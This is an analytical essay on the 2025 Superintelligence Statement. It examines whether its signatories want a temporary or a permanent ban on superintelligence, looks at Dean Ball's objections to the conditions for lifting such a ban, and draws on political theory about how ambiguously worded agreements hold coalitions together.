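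The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them makes a long wait look much better. The LessWrong post on the plainer ban argues that accepting even one more percentage point of extinction risk would be worthwhile only to avoid a very long delay. But once further waiting no longer reduces the risk, r is zero and no further delay is worth accepting. Counting future generations then strengthens the case against a permanent ban, which would give up most of what the future could hold if humanity needs superintelligence to reach its full potential.

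Tegmark also talks about the far future. He hopes that humanity will prosper for billions of years and spread into the cosmos. He seems to think that controllable tools could take people a long way towards this, so he would probably see less loss in a permanent ban than Soares would.

### If their allies refused to lift the ban

None of these four signatories appears to have said what he would do if both conditions were met and other supporters of the ban still refused to lift it.

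The LessWrong post on the plainer appeal comes nearest to discussing the problem. It concedes that a ban might outlast a real scientific consensus and public support, and gives nuclear power and the FDA, Tegmark's model for AI, as examples of regulation causing excessive delay. The post accepts this in exchange for lower risk. If people never become confident enough to lift a ban, the post argues, that would be a reason to have one, since the safety problem might be too hard to solve. This doesn't answer someone who believes that scientists have solved the safety problem and that the ban has stayed in place anyway.

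One commenter there advised researchers who reject a permanent ban to ally themselves with people who want one, even if they consider permanence impossible. This works well enough if supporters of a permanent ban are bound to lose eventually, but otherwise the researchers will have to campaign against their former allies.

Soares could face a conflict between MIRI's reasoning and the Statement sooner than the others would. If researchers solved alignment while most of the public still objected, MIRI's stated reason for stopping AI development would no longer apply, but the Statement he signed would still require the ban to continue.

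## Signatories who want the ban never to end

No famous signatory seems to have said outright that the ban on superintelligence should be permanent. Johnnie Moore, Stephen Fry and Yuval Noah Harari come closest, in short comments for the Future of Life Institute's press release, but someone who wanted only a temporary ban could have written most of what they wrote. A number of people who want a permanent ban almost certainly signed, since three in ten Americans in the institute's poll answered "never". Most of them gave only their names, so readers can only infer their reasons from what better-known people said.

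### Three objections that sound alike

Moore, an evangelical leader, told Hardin that he wants powerful AI tools that help cure diseases. He called the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". These three objections have different implications for how long a ban should last.

Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to make a mind greater than the human one should want a permanent ban, because proof that the machine was safe would not remove the objection. Someone who is worried about danger objects to today's methods of controlling AI, and would have no objection left if researchers found methods that worked. People who call superintelligence unnecessary are claiming that narrower tools are enough. That claim doesn't justify a ban of any length by itself, because many unnecessary things are legal, but it suggests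 that a long ban would sacrifice little.

The comments in the release divide up roughly like this:

| Signatory | Words | What they support | Do they fit "not yet" as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | "immoral" | An objection in principle, if he means more than recklessness | Possibly |
| Moore | "nobody knows how to control" | An objection to today's methods | Yes |
| Moore and Harari | "completely unnecessary" | The claim that tools are enough | Yes |
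| Fry | "neither understand nor control" | An objection to any method, now or later | Only if he is wrong about control |
| Mary Robinson | "undermine the very foundations of our common humanity" | Perhaps an objection in principle | Yes |
| Walter Kim | "without clear and morally informed parameters" | An objection to today's methods | Yes, clearly |
| Mark Beall | "without proper safeguards" | An objection to today's methods | Yes, clearly |

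Moore lists immorality separately from danger, which suggests that he objects to more than the danger. But an act can be immoral largely because it is dangerous, as drunk driving is. His previous sentence was about machines that nobody can control, so he may only have meant that building them now would be reckless. His comment is still better evidence of an objection in principle than anything else in the release.

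A signatory's faith or vocabulary doesn't reliably show whether they want the ban to end. Kim, also an evangelical leader, objects to a "race" to build superintelligence without moral limits, which implies that building it within such limits might be acceptable. Beall used the religious-sounding word "hubris", but only about superintelligence that lacks safeguards.

Fry's description of superintelligence as "a frontier too far" sounds final, but his reasons are that it is unknowable and highly risky, and that "by definition" nobody could control it. The Statement defines superintelligence only by how well a system performs, which does not rule out human control. If researchers did learn to control one, Fry's argument about control would no longer hold, though he might well object for another reason.

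Harari expects superintelligence to "likely break the very operating system of human civilization", presumably meaning the institutions and shared beliefs that hold societies together. Even a system that obeyed its owners perfectly could do that, so proof that superintelligence can be controlled might not reassure him. But the word "likely" suggests that he is making a forecast that evidence could change.

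### If tools are enough

The word "unnecessary" leads to a better argument for a permanent ban than it first appears to. Let B be the good that superintelligence would do beyond what controllable tools can do, p the risk of disaster that remains after the best possible safety work, and L the loss if disaster strikes. Building superintelligence makes sense only if:

B > p × L

If superintelligence is unnecessary in the strict sense, it has no benefit, so any risk above zero outweighs it. thezvi, who would let developers build it one day, doubts that anyone can reduce the risk to zero. Someone who agrees with Moore about the benefits and with thezvi about the risk should therefore want a permanent ban, even without a moral or religious premise.

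But the argument depends on B being very close to zero. If p is one in 10,000 and L is the world's 8.2 billion people, the expected loss is 820,000 lives. Superintelligence would then be worth building if it saved more than 820,000 people whom tools could not save. More people than that die every week, so it would be enough for superintelligence to start preventing those deaths a week before tools could. Counting future generations makes L enormous, and the argument then works unless those generations would need superintelligence too.

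Soares and Yudkowsky would regard a permanent ban as a tragedy because they think controllable tools would leave a great deal undone. Harari says only that such tools would deliver AI's benefits "far more reliably and safely", and someone could believe that about the next 20 years but not about the next 500.

### What Benanti and Harari had already signed

Hardin lists Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Vatican on AI, but does not quote him. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), addressed to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders, is better evidence of his views and further evidence of Harari's. It is dated 12 September, about six weeks before the Statement. Its 18 listed drafters include Benanti, who was the scientific coordinator, as well as Harari, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark.

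*Fraternità nell'era dell'IA* (2025) calls for a ban on superintelligence "until there is broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public has clearly agreed. These are nearly the Statement's two conditions, but with "until" in place of "not lifted before". The Italian text has the same construction.

Elsewhere, the appeal calls for permanent prohibitions. AI "must never be allowed to make life-or-death decisions", and no government may give it legal personhood or rights. For superintelligence, the appeal sets a condition instead of a permanent ban. This difference counts against describing either Benanti or Harari as a "never" advocate.

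The joint text doesn't settle the matter, because it shows what each drafter could accept, which may not be what some of them wanted. A member of the group recalls in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) that they worked line by line, sometimes heatedly, debated what "superintelligence" meant and even argued over commas. Harari followed the work online. With Bengio in the group, a drafter who wanted a permanent ban might have had to accept one that could be lifted.

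The appeal also contains principles that would still apply after both conditions were met. The drafters wrote that artificial processing, "however sophisticated", must never devalue human intelligence, and that AI should not make humanity redundant. A system that outperformed every human at essentially every cognitive task might do both, even if it were safe and popular. Someone who interpreted these principles strictly could support the appeal's conditional ban and still have grounds to oppose superintelligence permanently.

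### Beck, Bannon and Allen

The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck explained his decision to sign in an interview with Tegmark, written up by Blaze Media. He objected to the risk of losing control, warning of "the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology", and urged his audience to sign too. Tegmark had just told him about human cloning, which became so stigmatised that "it just didn't happen", and about medicines, which governments allow once companies meet safety standards. The first is a precedent for a permanent ban and the second for a temporary one, and a listener could have signed with either in mind.

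In December 2025 Beck proposed a constitutional amendment to permanently bar AI from becoming a legal person, as Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) reports. He fears that companies will campaign for AI to have civil rights, and that once it has them nobody will be able to shut it down. The amendment would apply to any nonhuman intelligence "regardless of its capabilities or autonomy", including a superintelligent one, but under its last clause it would not prohibit the use of AI for lawful purposes. Congress could still ban superintelligence separately, but Beck does not seem to have asked for a permanent ban on it.

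Steve Bannon's later demands are also conditional. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies sent the president a letter asking him to have AI vetted before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Vetting makes sense only if some systems can pass, though Bannon could want the government to vet ordinary models and ban superintelligence for good. In September, Inskeep's *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed* (2026) presented him as wanting AI development reined in. Nicastro's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (2026) reports that Bannon also headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" with Senator Bernie Sanders that month, but sharing a stage did not commit him to Sanders's policies.

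Joe Allen, formerly the "transhumanism editor" of Bannon's *War Room* podcast, makes the broadest complaints of the three, although Hardin does not name him among the signatories. Another Blaze Media article reports that he defines transhumanism as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Debating the investor Joe Lonsdale in Dallas in September 2026, Allen said that AI was deranging children, taking over education and making relationships more synthetic. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) also quotes his complaint that billionaires make the decisions and "we were not consulted".

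Most of this concerns AI that people already use, so a ban on superintelligence would not satisfy Allen even while it lasted. His remarks in Dallas do not make clear whether he thinks such a ban should ever end.

### Whether consensus and buy-in would satisfy them

A person who signed out of fear of losing control, as Beck did, would have little reason to object to lifting the ban once both of the Statement's conditions were met, provided they trusted the scientists. People who signed for the other reasons would be harder to satisfy.

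Bannon has warned for more than a year that AI could devastate employment, as Axios notes. A safe superintelligence could still take people's jobs, and might take more of them, because employers would be more willing to hand work to a machine they could control. Scientific consensus on safety would therefore not address this worry. Public buy-in might, if voters approved superintelligence in exchange for something like a guaranteed income, but a worker who voted against the deal would still lose out.

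Public buy-in answers Allen's complaint that nobody consulted people like him, at least if the consultation is honest. It does less to prevent the concentration of power. A majority could approve superintelligence and find ten years later that the company that built it had become more powerful than the government. The Rome drafters addressed this danger separately by asking that no group or nation monopolise AI's benefits.

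The conditions for lifting the ban are irrelevant to those who think human dignity or divine law forbids making superintelligence. Scientists cannot test whether something is immoral, and people who believe in inherent dignity usually do not think a majority can vote it away. If Moore meant "immoral" in this sense, scientific consensus and public buy-in would not answer his objection.

### Signing a text that has conditions in it

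People who want the ban never to end may sign the Statement because they expect its conditions never to hold, regard them as necessary but not sufficient, or plan to vote against ending the ban. They also have a practical reason to sign, since the Statement already asks governments for the ban they want and puts their names next to those of Bengio and Hinton, who might not have signed a call for a permanent ban.

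By signing the statement, they have agreed only on the earliest point at which the ban may end. That is a good reply to an opponent who might say they have conceded that it may end. Similarly, a pacifist who signs a petition against going to war without a vote in parliament can march against the war after the vote without contradicting herself.

Her opponents will still say, "You asked for a vote and you got one," and most people will think they have a point. Her campaign encouraged people to believe that a vote was what she cared about, and some of her fellow signatories signed on that understanding. She can defend her consistency, but she will be explaining an old petition when she wants to be talking about the war.

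Signatories who want a permanent ban should expect the same treatment, especially since the institute does it to others. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* noted that the Statement came with comments from people who had not signed it, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Altman's successors can use the Statement against its signatories in the same way that the institute can use Altman's old warnings against him. They can also quote the "until" in Hardin's paraphrase. A signatory can easily disown a reporter's summary, such as the one by Reuters, but Hardin's is harder to disown because it came from the organiser.

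How well the reply works will depend on what else the person has said publicly. It would work fairly well for Moore, because he called superintelligence immoral on the day the Statement came out. Fry's comment would weaken his reply, because his stated reason was that control is impossible, and by then the scientists would have agreed that it is possible. Benanti would have to explain why a document he coordinated used "never" for machines that decide who lives or dies but "until" for superintelligence.

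Anyone who wants a permanent ban can avoid most of this trouble by saying so before the conditions for lifting a ban are met, because saying so afterwards starts to look like an excuse. In September 2026 Sanders called for "a permanent BAN on superintelligence" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). His demand includes no condition for lifting the ban that an opponent could quote.

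## Critics who object to the conditions themselves

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who debated Max Tegmark, objected to the conditions for lifting the ban more than to the ban itself. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that he "would have remained silent" if the text had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". His concern was "the 'until proven safe' issue".

Ball prefers a permanent ban to one that can end, even though it is stricter, because his main argument applies only to a ban that somebody hopes to lift. Daniel Kokotajlo told Ball he was surprised by this, since he had thought the clause allowing the ban to be lifted was a concession to people like Ball.

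### Ball's argument

1. The ban can end only when scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe.
2. Scientists can't find that out by speculating. Somebody has to build the system, or at least big parts of it, and test it in a confined setting.
3. The ban makes this illegal without special permission, so only an authorised group could do the research.
4. That group would have a monopoly, and under an international ban it might be a global cartel of governments.
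5. Such a monopoly would be more dangerous than the present race between private laboratories.

Ball set out most of this in the debate that Shapira hosted. He had made the last point more forcefully in his first response to the Statement, which Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* summarises. He expected a "sanctioned venue and institution" under governments that already have armies and police, and called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", though he didn't think the current race was ideal either.

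He told Shapira that his nightmare is a tyranny in which a few people control a tool of violence without real democratic legitimacy, a middle class lives off its legal privileges, and people in a large underclass have little say over their own lives. He thinks licensing could make this substantially more likely.

### Gathering evidence during a ban

The later steps depend on the second, since nobody would need to authorise a laboratory if scientists could judge safety without building anything. Ball slightly overstated the condition, because the Statement requires broad consensus, which scientists can reach without proof. Simeon, who argued with Ball online, said that developers can prove safety before they build. Even thezvi, who signed the Statement, disagrees with Simeon.

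In the debate, Ball illustrated the difficulty with aviation. Regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbines, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write a similar list for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that a regulator needs only the overall result, such as the average flight hours before a failure, and can leave the method to the company. But engineers can estimate that number because people have flown a great many planes. Tegmark's example of calculating a reactor's meltdown risk before building it has the same weakness, since those calculations draw on experience with earlier reactors.

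MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives an idea of how much testing could continue. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller training runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models.

Safety researchers would therefore have plenty to study. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train as the upper limit allows, and according to the paper, "far tougher alignment challenges" will probably appear only at advanced levels of capability. If that is right, decades of work on permitted models might teach scientists little about superintelligence, which would strongly support Ball's second step.

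The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. The paper estimates that the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Without limits on research, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today, the most the treaty allows, would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. This is a good reason for the limits, but the paper concedes that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Ball had said he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under the Statement.

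Slowing research might avoid some of this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 and doesn't think people can prevent it altogether. If several laboratories kept testing at a slower pace, nobody would have to hand the work to a single authorised group.

### How well the replies work

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first establish that many of them care about a problem and then work out specific plans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports the same defence. His argument answers the complaint that the Statement lacks detail, but it doesn't address any of Ball's five steps. Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made sense. However, abolitionists did not offer to allow slavery again once it was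 safe, so the comparison suits a permanent ban better than a temporary one.

Alexander also doubted that a ban would take the form Ball imagined, which disputes the third and fourth steps of Ball's argument, and he asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. The second reply is the strongest anyone made, because it requires comparing the risks of a ban with the risks of having none. Ball thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, so he can reasonably fear a government monopoly more. But someone as worried about losing control of AI as Tegmark is should accept the monopoly if it substantially reduces that risk.

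Ball's low estimate comes partly from his view that superintelligence won't be very powerful. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of his essays, objects that an AI would only have to be more capable than people, not all-powerful, to wipe them out. This is a fair objection to an argument about omnipotence, but it doesn't show how likely such a disaster is.

MIRI's paper mostly accepts the fourth step. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing its treaty, and the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a "globally-monitored AI development project". The paper also admits that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. But it disputes the fifth step, arguing that in a private race perhaps one to ten people would come to control the world's most powerful technology. Ball's preferred course could therefore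 lead to the concentration of power he fears.

Simeon also disputed the third step. He said governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that Ball had assumed a version of the ban that gave up far more than necessary. Tegmark's example of dangerous pathogens supports Simeon's point. Researchers who work on them need special facilities and prior approval, but many laboratories have both.

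This works only if an accident in one laboratory is survivable. If each of ten laboratories had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A cautious government would therefore license very few laboratories, which would bring back most of the monopoly Ball describes.

Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The example also doesn't address Ball's main argument, because nobody was trying to find out when child labour would be safe enough to resume.

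It is a better answer to Ball's separate worry about definitions. He expected that by about 2030 a system might largely solve mathematics without threatening anyone, and that a badly drafted law would ban it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a recent bill. But as Tegmark said, experts can improve a definition after the public has agreed on the aim.

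### Would Ball have stayed silent?

thezvi suspects that Ball would have objected to a plain "never" too. A permanent ban needs the same legal definition of superintelligence, and other countries could ignore it just as easily. Ball told Tegmark that slowing down while others did not would be "a really big cost".

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* makes a stronger version of the objection about other countries, arguing that a Western ban would move research to China, rogue states and criminals. MIRI's paper agrees that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and concludes that China has to join. Tegmark thinks China's leaders would have their own reasons to join, since they would not let a company build something that might overthrow them.

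Perhaps Ball would have ignored a permanent ban as a moral declaration, but took "until proven safe" as a programme that governments might carry out. He also said he could have been open to a statement asking laboratories for guarantees about their test results. So he objects to making everyone stop until somebody has met the safety conditions, not to safety conditions as such.

His preference is unusual even among critics. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, could see the case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposed a permanent ban. The plainer appeal in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* lost some researchers' support because it had no clause for lifting the ban.

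### Objections to public buy-in

Ball's five steps concern the first condition, scientific consensus. A commenter on Tegmark's LessWrong post objected only to the second, public buy-in, and would "happily sign" a text whose only condition was scientific consensus. The commenter had signed the 2023 extinction statement but didn't want polls or votes to settle a critical question. The commenter argued that people instinctively dislike free speech, immigration and free markets, and that the world would be much worse if each had needed popular approval. The commenter acknowledged that the Statement doesn't require a referendum, but thought a vote was the most likely way to measure buy-in.

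Ball's version of this worry is that people might vote on grounds other than a model's danger. If the Supreme Court had to decide whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he said, he wouldn't worry about the outcome. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a useful model because it would eliminate jobs.

Ball predicted that many signatories had vaguer concerns than Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed that they had signed for many different reasons. So Ball is probably right that some signatories would use a ban against systems that scientists considered safe.

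### The company heads

Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally invited the head of every leading US AI company to sign, and that none did. Someone at a top company told Tegmark that he would have signed but feared for his career. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI thought signing would not harm their career, but declined because they thought the text was too vague to turn into good law and a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy.

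Some AI executives have made remarks that come close to the Statement. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Dario Amodei has wished for more time. The post argues that they should therefore sign.

One reply there suggests why executives might not sign. An executive who calls for everyone to stop but doesn't intend to stop alone looks like a hypocrite. The commenter wanted the text to say explicitly that any commitment applied only if the world coordinated. The Statement arguably implies this already, since a prohibition would bind every company, but a chief executive who signed would still have to explain every new model.

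Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the leading Western laboratories, some of them senior, have since signed a similar request, which asks the US government to help pace AI progress.

### Tegmark's two camps

In the same post, Tegmark divides people who work on AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country built it first. Camp B doesn't want to race. He writes that both camps signed the 2023 extinction statement, but that the 2025 Statement separates them.

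Several readers rejected the division. One argued that the title encouraged people to take sides, when they were really "a bunch of confused humans in a complex domain" who might change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also calls the framing counterproductive. Another critic wanted global coordination, but also wanted safety work for a world in which the race continues, and thought that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Someone with these views could support a ban that applied to everyone and still work at a leading laboratory, so the Statement separates the camps less neatly than Tegmark suggests.

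Camp B also contains both the "not yet" and the "never" positions. One commenter thought this hardly mattered because both groups recommend the same thing for now. Another pointed out that some people's first choice is to wait until superintelligence is safe, their second is to build it soon and try to make it safe, and their last is a permanent ban.

Whether such people should support a ban depends on how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose one of them scores waiting at 100, building soon at 60 and never building at 0. If the ban has probability q of becoming permanent, its expected score is 100 × (1 − q), which is higher than the score for building soon only if q is below 40%.

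### Critics who wanted a stricter text

Nobody seems to have refused to sign the Statement because it allows the ban to end. When a LessWrong commenter asked for examples of people who never want superintelligence, others suggested the campaign group Stop AI and the writer Émile Torres, but cited no criticism of the Statement by either.

One signatory, commenting on thezvi's post, objected to the statement's scope and wanted to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well, meaning AI that can do roughly what a person can. The signatory argued that adding hardware to an AGI would make it think faster or let it run many copies, which would already be superintelligence. Another commenter shared the aim but thought too few people yet agreed with it for a joint statement. MIRI's treaty is closer to the signatory's position, since it would halt progress before anyone built an AGI that could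 automate AI research.

The case against ever lifting a ban appears in a discussion that wasn't about the Statement. A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, wants AGI banned for at least a very long time and finds it plausible "that there is no time t" at which making an AI more capable than humans would be fine. Someone sure that no such time exists could fairly object that the Statement's conditions encourage governments to look for one, and that scientists and voters might both wrongly decide they had found it.

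## Whether open wording strengthens or weakens a coalition

Open wording helps a coalition form, because people can join without settling everything they disagree about. It may also make the coalition easier to break later, because those disagreements remain. Political theorists have explained why such agreements form and sometimes last, and political scientists have measured how well diverse coalitions and vague candidates do. Much less of this research covers what happens to a coalition after it wins.

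### Agreeing on a result but not on the reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how people in legal disputes reach decisions without agreeing on fundamental principles. They agree on the result and a narrow explanation for it, and say no more about theory than the case needs. Two judges might both rule that a town may not close a newspaper, one because she thinks free debate leads to the truth and the other because he distrusts officials. When people disagree about something abstract, Sunstein writes, they move to something more particular. He thinks such agreements make a society more stable and let people with different beliefs show each other respect.

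The first half of the Statement is an agreement of this kind. Glenn Beck can ask for a ban because he fears losing control of AI, and Johnnie Moore can ask for one because he thinks superintelligence is immoral, without either having to persuade the other.

In the lifting clause, by contrast, signatories agree on abstract phrases, "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", but disagree about what they mean in practice. Sunstein's remedy of agreeing on particulars would not help here, because a more specific clause, such as one that lifted the ban at 60% public support, would drive many of them away. According to thezvi, Dean Ball made much the same point when he said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

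Amy Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that societies can use incompletely theorised agreements to make progress over time without first agreeing on a complete ideal. By that reasoning, the signatories can agree on a ban, then on inspections, then on money for safety research, without deciding now whether the best future includes superintelligence. This seems right for most steps, but those who want a temporary ban and those who want a permanent one will disagree about lifting it.

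Philosophers also disagree about whether such an agreement can justify a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, who want a law to rest on reasons that citizens share or can at least appreciate, from convergence theorists, who allow each citizen to support it for reasons that others reject. A ban that rested on both Moore's reasons and Beck's would satisfy only the convergence theorists.

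### A consensus that survives a change of power

John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, set a higher standard. He asked how a democracy could stay stable for generations when its citizens disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He answered that they might all support the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. In his example, one person supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, and another because he accepts the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no complete moral theory but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

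Rawls contrasts this overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants thought a ruler should repress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration if it had become dominant. Rawls's test is whether people would still support the agreement if their own side grew strong enough to do without it.

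The Statement does better than one might expect when tested by what each camp would do if it won every election. Both camps would keep the ban until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably, with the possible exception of Nate Soares. After that, supporters of a temporary ban would lift it, while supporters of a permanent ban would keep it.

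The Statement also covers much less than the agreement Rawls had in mind, whose principles would apply to all of a society's main institutions and which citizens would support on moral grounds. The Statement calls for a single prohibition, and a person can sign it purely to protect his job. Rawls adds that people must agree on how to assess evidence, or they cannot tell whether anyone has met their principles. The clause on lifting the prohibition has no rules for assessing evidence, and Rawls calls an agreement without such rules "worthless".

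Rawls thinks, though, that over generations people can come to value a truce for its own sake. He notes that Europeans accepted toleration reluctantly after the Reformation, because the alternative was endless civil war. Most people's moral views are fairly loose, so if they notice a conflict between those views and an arrangement that works, they may adjust the views.

Signatories' views could change in the same way under a ban on superintelligence. Someone who signed to gain time might become content with narrower AI tools, and someone who wanted a permanent ban might become open to lifting it as safety research succeeded. Either change would make the coalition less likely to split. But Rawls was describing institutions that had already worked for a long time, and the ban does not exist yet.

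### Vague goals in organisations

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made a related argument about organisations in 1984. He argued that managers often do better with what he called strategic ambiguity than with the clarity they were usually advised to aim for, because employees can interpret a vague goal differently and still feel that they share it. A university that promises "excellence in teaching and research" does not have to say which comes first. Vague goals also let an organisation change course without appearing to break its word, and let its leaders deny an interpretation that turns out to be embarrassing.

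When a university can fund only one of two readings of its goal, its president can decide which one applies. The Statement's signatories have nobody with that authority. The Future of Life Institute wrote the Statement, but it cannot decide what Glenn Beck or Yoshua Bengio meant by signing it.

### Finding out how many others agree

A short, open text can also show people that others share their concern. Suppose that 60 of the 100 members of a parliament privately want to ban superintelligence, but each will say so only if at least 30 others already have. All 60 stay silent, and each may conclude that hardly anyone agrees. If an organiser privately collects 35 of their signatures and publishes them together, the other 25 can speak up.

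Now suppose that 20 of the 35 would refuse to sign a permanent ban, and the other 15 would refuse to sign any letter that promised the ban would end. A letter that specified either kind of ban could collect at most 20 names, too few to persuade anyone else to speak. A letter that left the question open would collect all 35.

This is roughly how supporters defend the Statement. thezvi writes that "we very clearly do not yet have" the common knowledge the institute hoped to create. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It noted that critics used to dismiss the whole subject for lacking mainstream scientific and public support, which is harder to do now.

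Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. If others in the industry think so too, visible public opposition could affect what companies do even without a law.

The list of names shows only how many people accept the sentence. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who signed, wrote that "an important global consensus is emerging". There may be a consensus on banning superintelligence now. In the imaginary parliament, a reader who assumed that all 35 signers wanted a permanent ban would be wrong about 20 of them.

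### How an open text can cause trouble later

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately vague wording that lets opposing sides sign the same text. A well-known example is the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. The parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Many unionists took this to mean that the Irish Republican Army had to start disarming before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could sit in government. Sinn Féin answered that it had promised only to use its influence.

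The vague promise let each side recommend the agreement to its own supporters, and a clear one might well have prevented an agreement. But the dispute over weapons led the British government to suspend Northern Ireland's new government about ten weeks after it took office. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. By then the Ulster Unionist Party, which had backed the agreement, had lost its lead among unionist voters to a party that had opposed it. So the ambiguity probably helped to secure peace, but some of the politicians who accepted it lost their careers as a result.

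Postponing a dispute is riskier when the stakes are likely to rise. At present, nobody has much to gain or lose from whether a ban on superintelligence is permanent. Once a laboratory had a design that most scientists called safe, patients would be hoping for cures and investors would have billions at stake, and supporters of a temporary ban and of a permanent one would find it harder to compromise. But by then the evidence might have changed the minds of signatories who had thought control impossible.

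Opponents of a ban could also try to win over only the supporters who want proof of safety. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 30% of American adults answered "never" and 34% wanted proof of safety first. If a company announced such proof and convinced just under half of the second group, or 15% of all adults, support for the ban would fall from 64% to 49%, even if nobody in the "never" group changed their mind.

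A plainly worded ban would face the same numbers, because those 34% would still be waiting for proof. But the Statement also gives the company a good argument, since it could say it had met terms that supporters of a permanent ban had signed too.

The offer might instead go to people who want some permanent bans. Someone who cares most about human dignity might accept a weaker rule on superintelligence in exchange for a permanent bar on legal personhood for AI, like the one Beck has proposed.

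Whichever wing lost would probably feel cheated, and the open wording would make its complaint believable. If the ban ended, "never" supporters could say that their allies had used their names to support a ban they always planned to give up. If it stayed in place, "not yet" supporters could say that their allies had never been serious about the conditions for lifting it.

### Whether varied coalitions get more of what they want

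Political scientists have tested one part of the case for open wording, whether it helps to have very different people on the same side. Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Some combined different kinds of interests, such as business associations and non-governmental organisations, and others did not.

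More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about lacking broad support when many groups are active, and that outside competition gives unlikely partners more reason to put up with the difficulty of working together. Since AI attracts a great deal of lobbying, her result suggests that diversity would help a coalition against superintelligence.

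Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, studied more than 4,700 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014. He describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Most bills die in committee, so he looked at which ones committees took up. Committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

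Lorenz thinks committee chairs take diverse support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. The pattern was stronger under divided government, when chairs most need such a sign. In his account, the 2017 Republican tax cuts passed, although more organisations opposed than supported them, because the supporters represented more kinds of interests. The Republican health care bill that failed the same year had more diverse opposition than support.

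A third study, *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Maraam Dwidar, 2021), covers comments that organisations signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisations, but not those from bipartisan coalitions or ones dominated by business. Larger and better-funded coalitions also had more influence.

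Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence on issues that drew little attention, whereas Junk found that diversity helped coalitions only on issues that drew a lot. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Dwidar studied the influence of coalitions in general and Junk studied the effect of making them more diverse. Officials who write technical rules may also respond to different things than elected politicians do. The studies give no reason to think that diverse coalitions do better in every setting.

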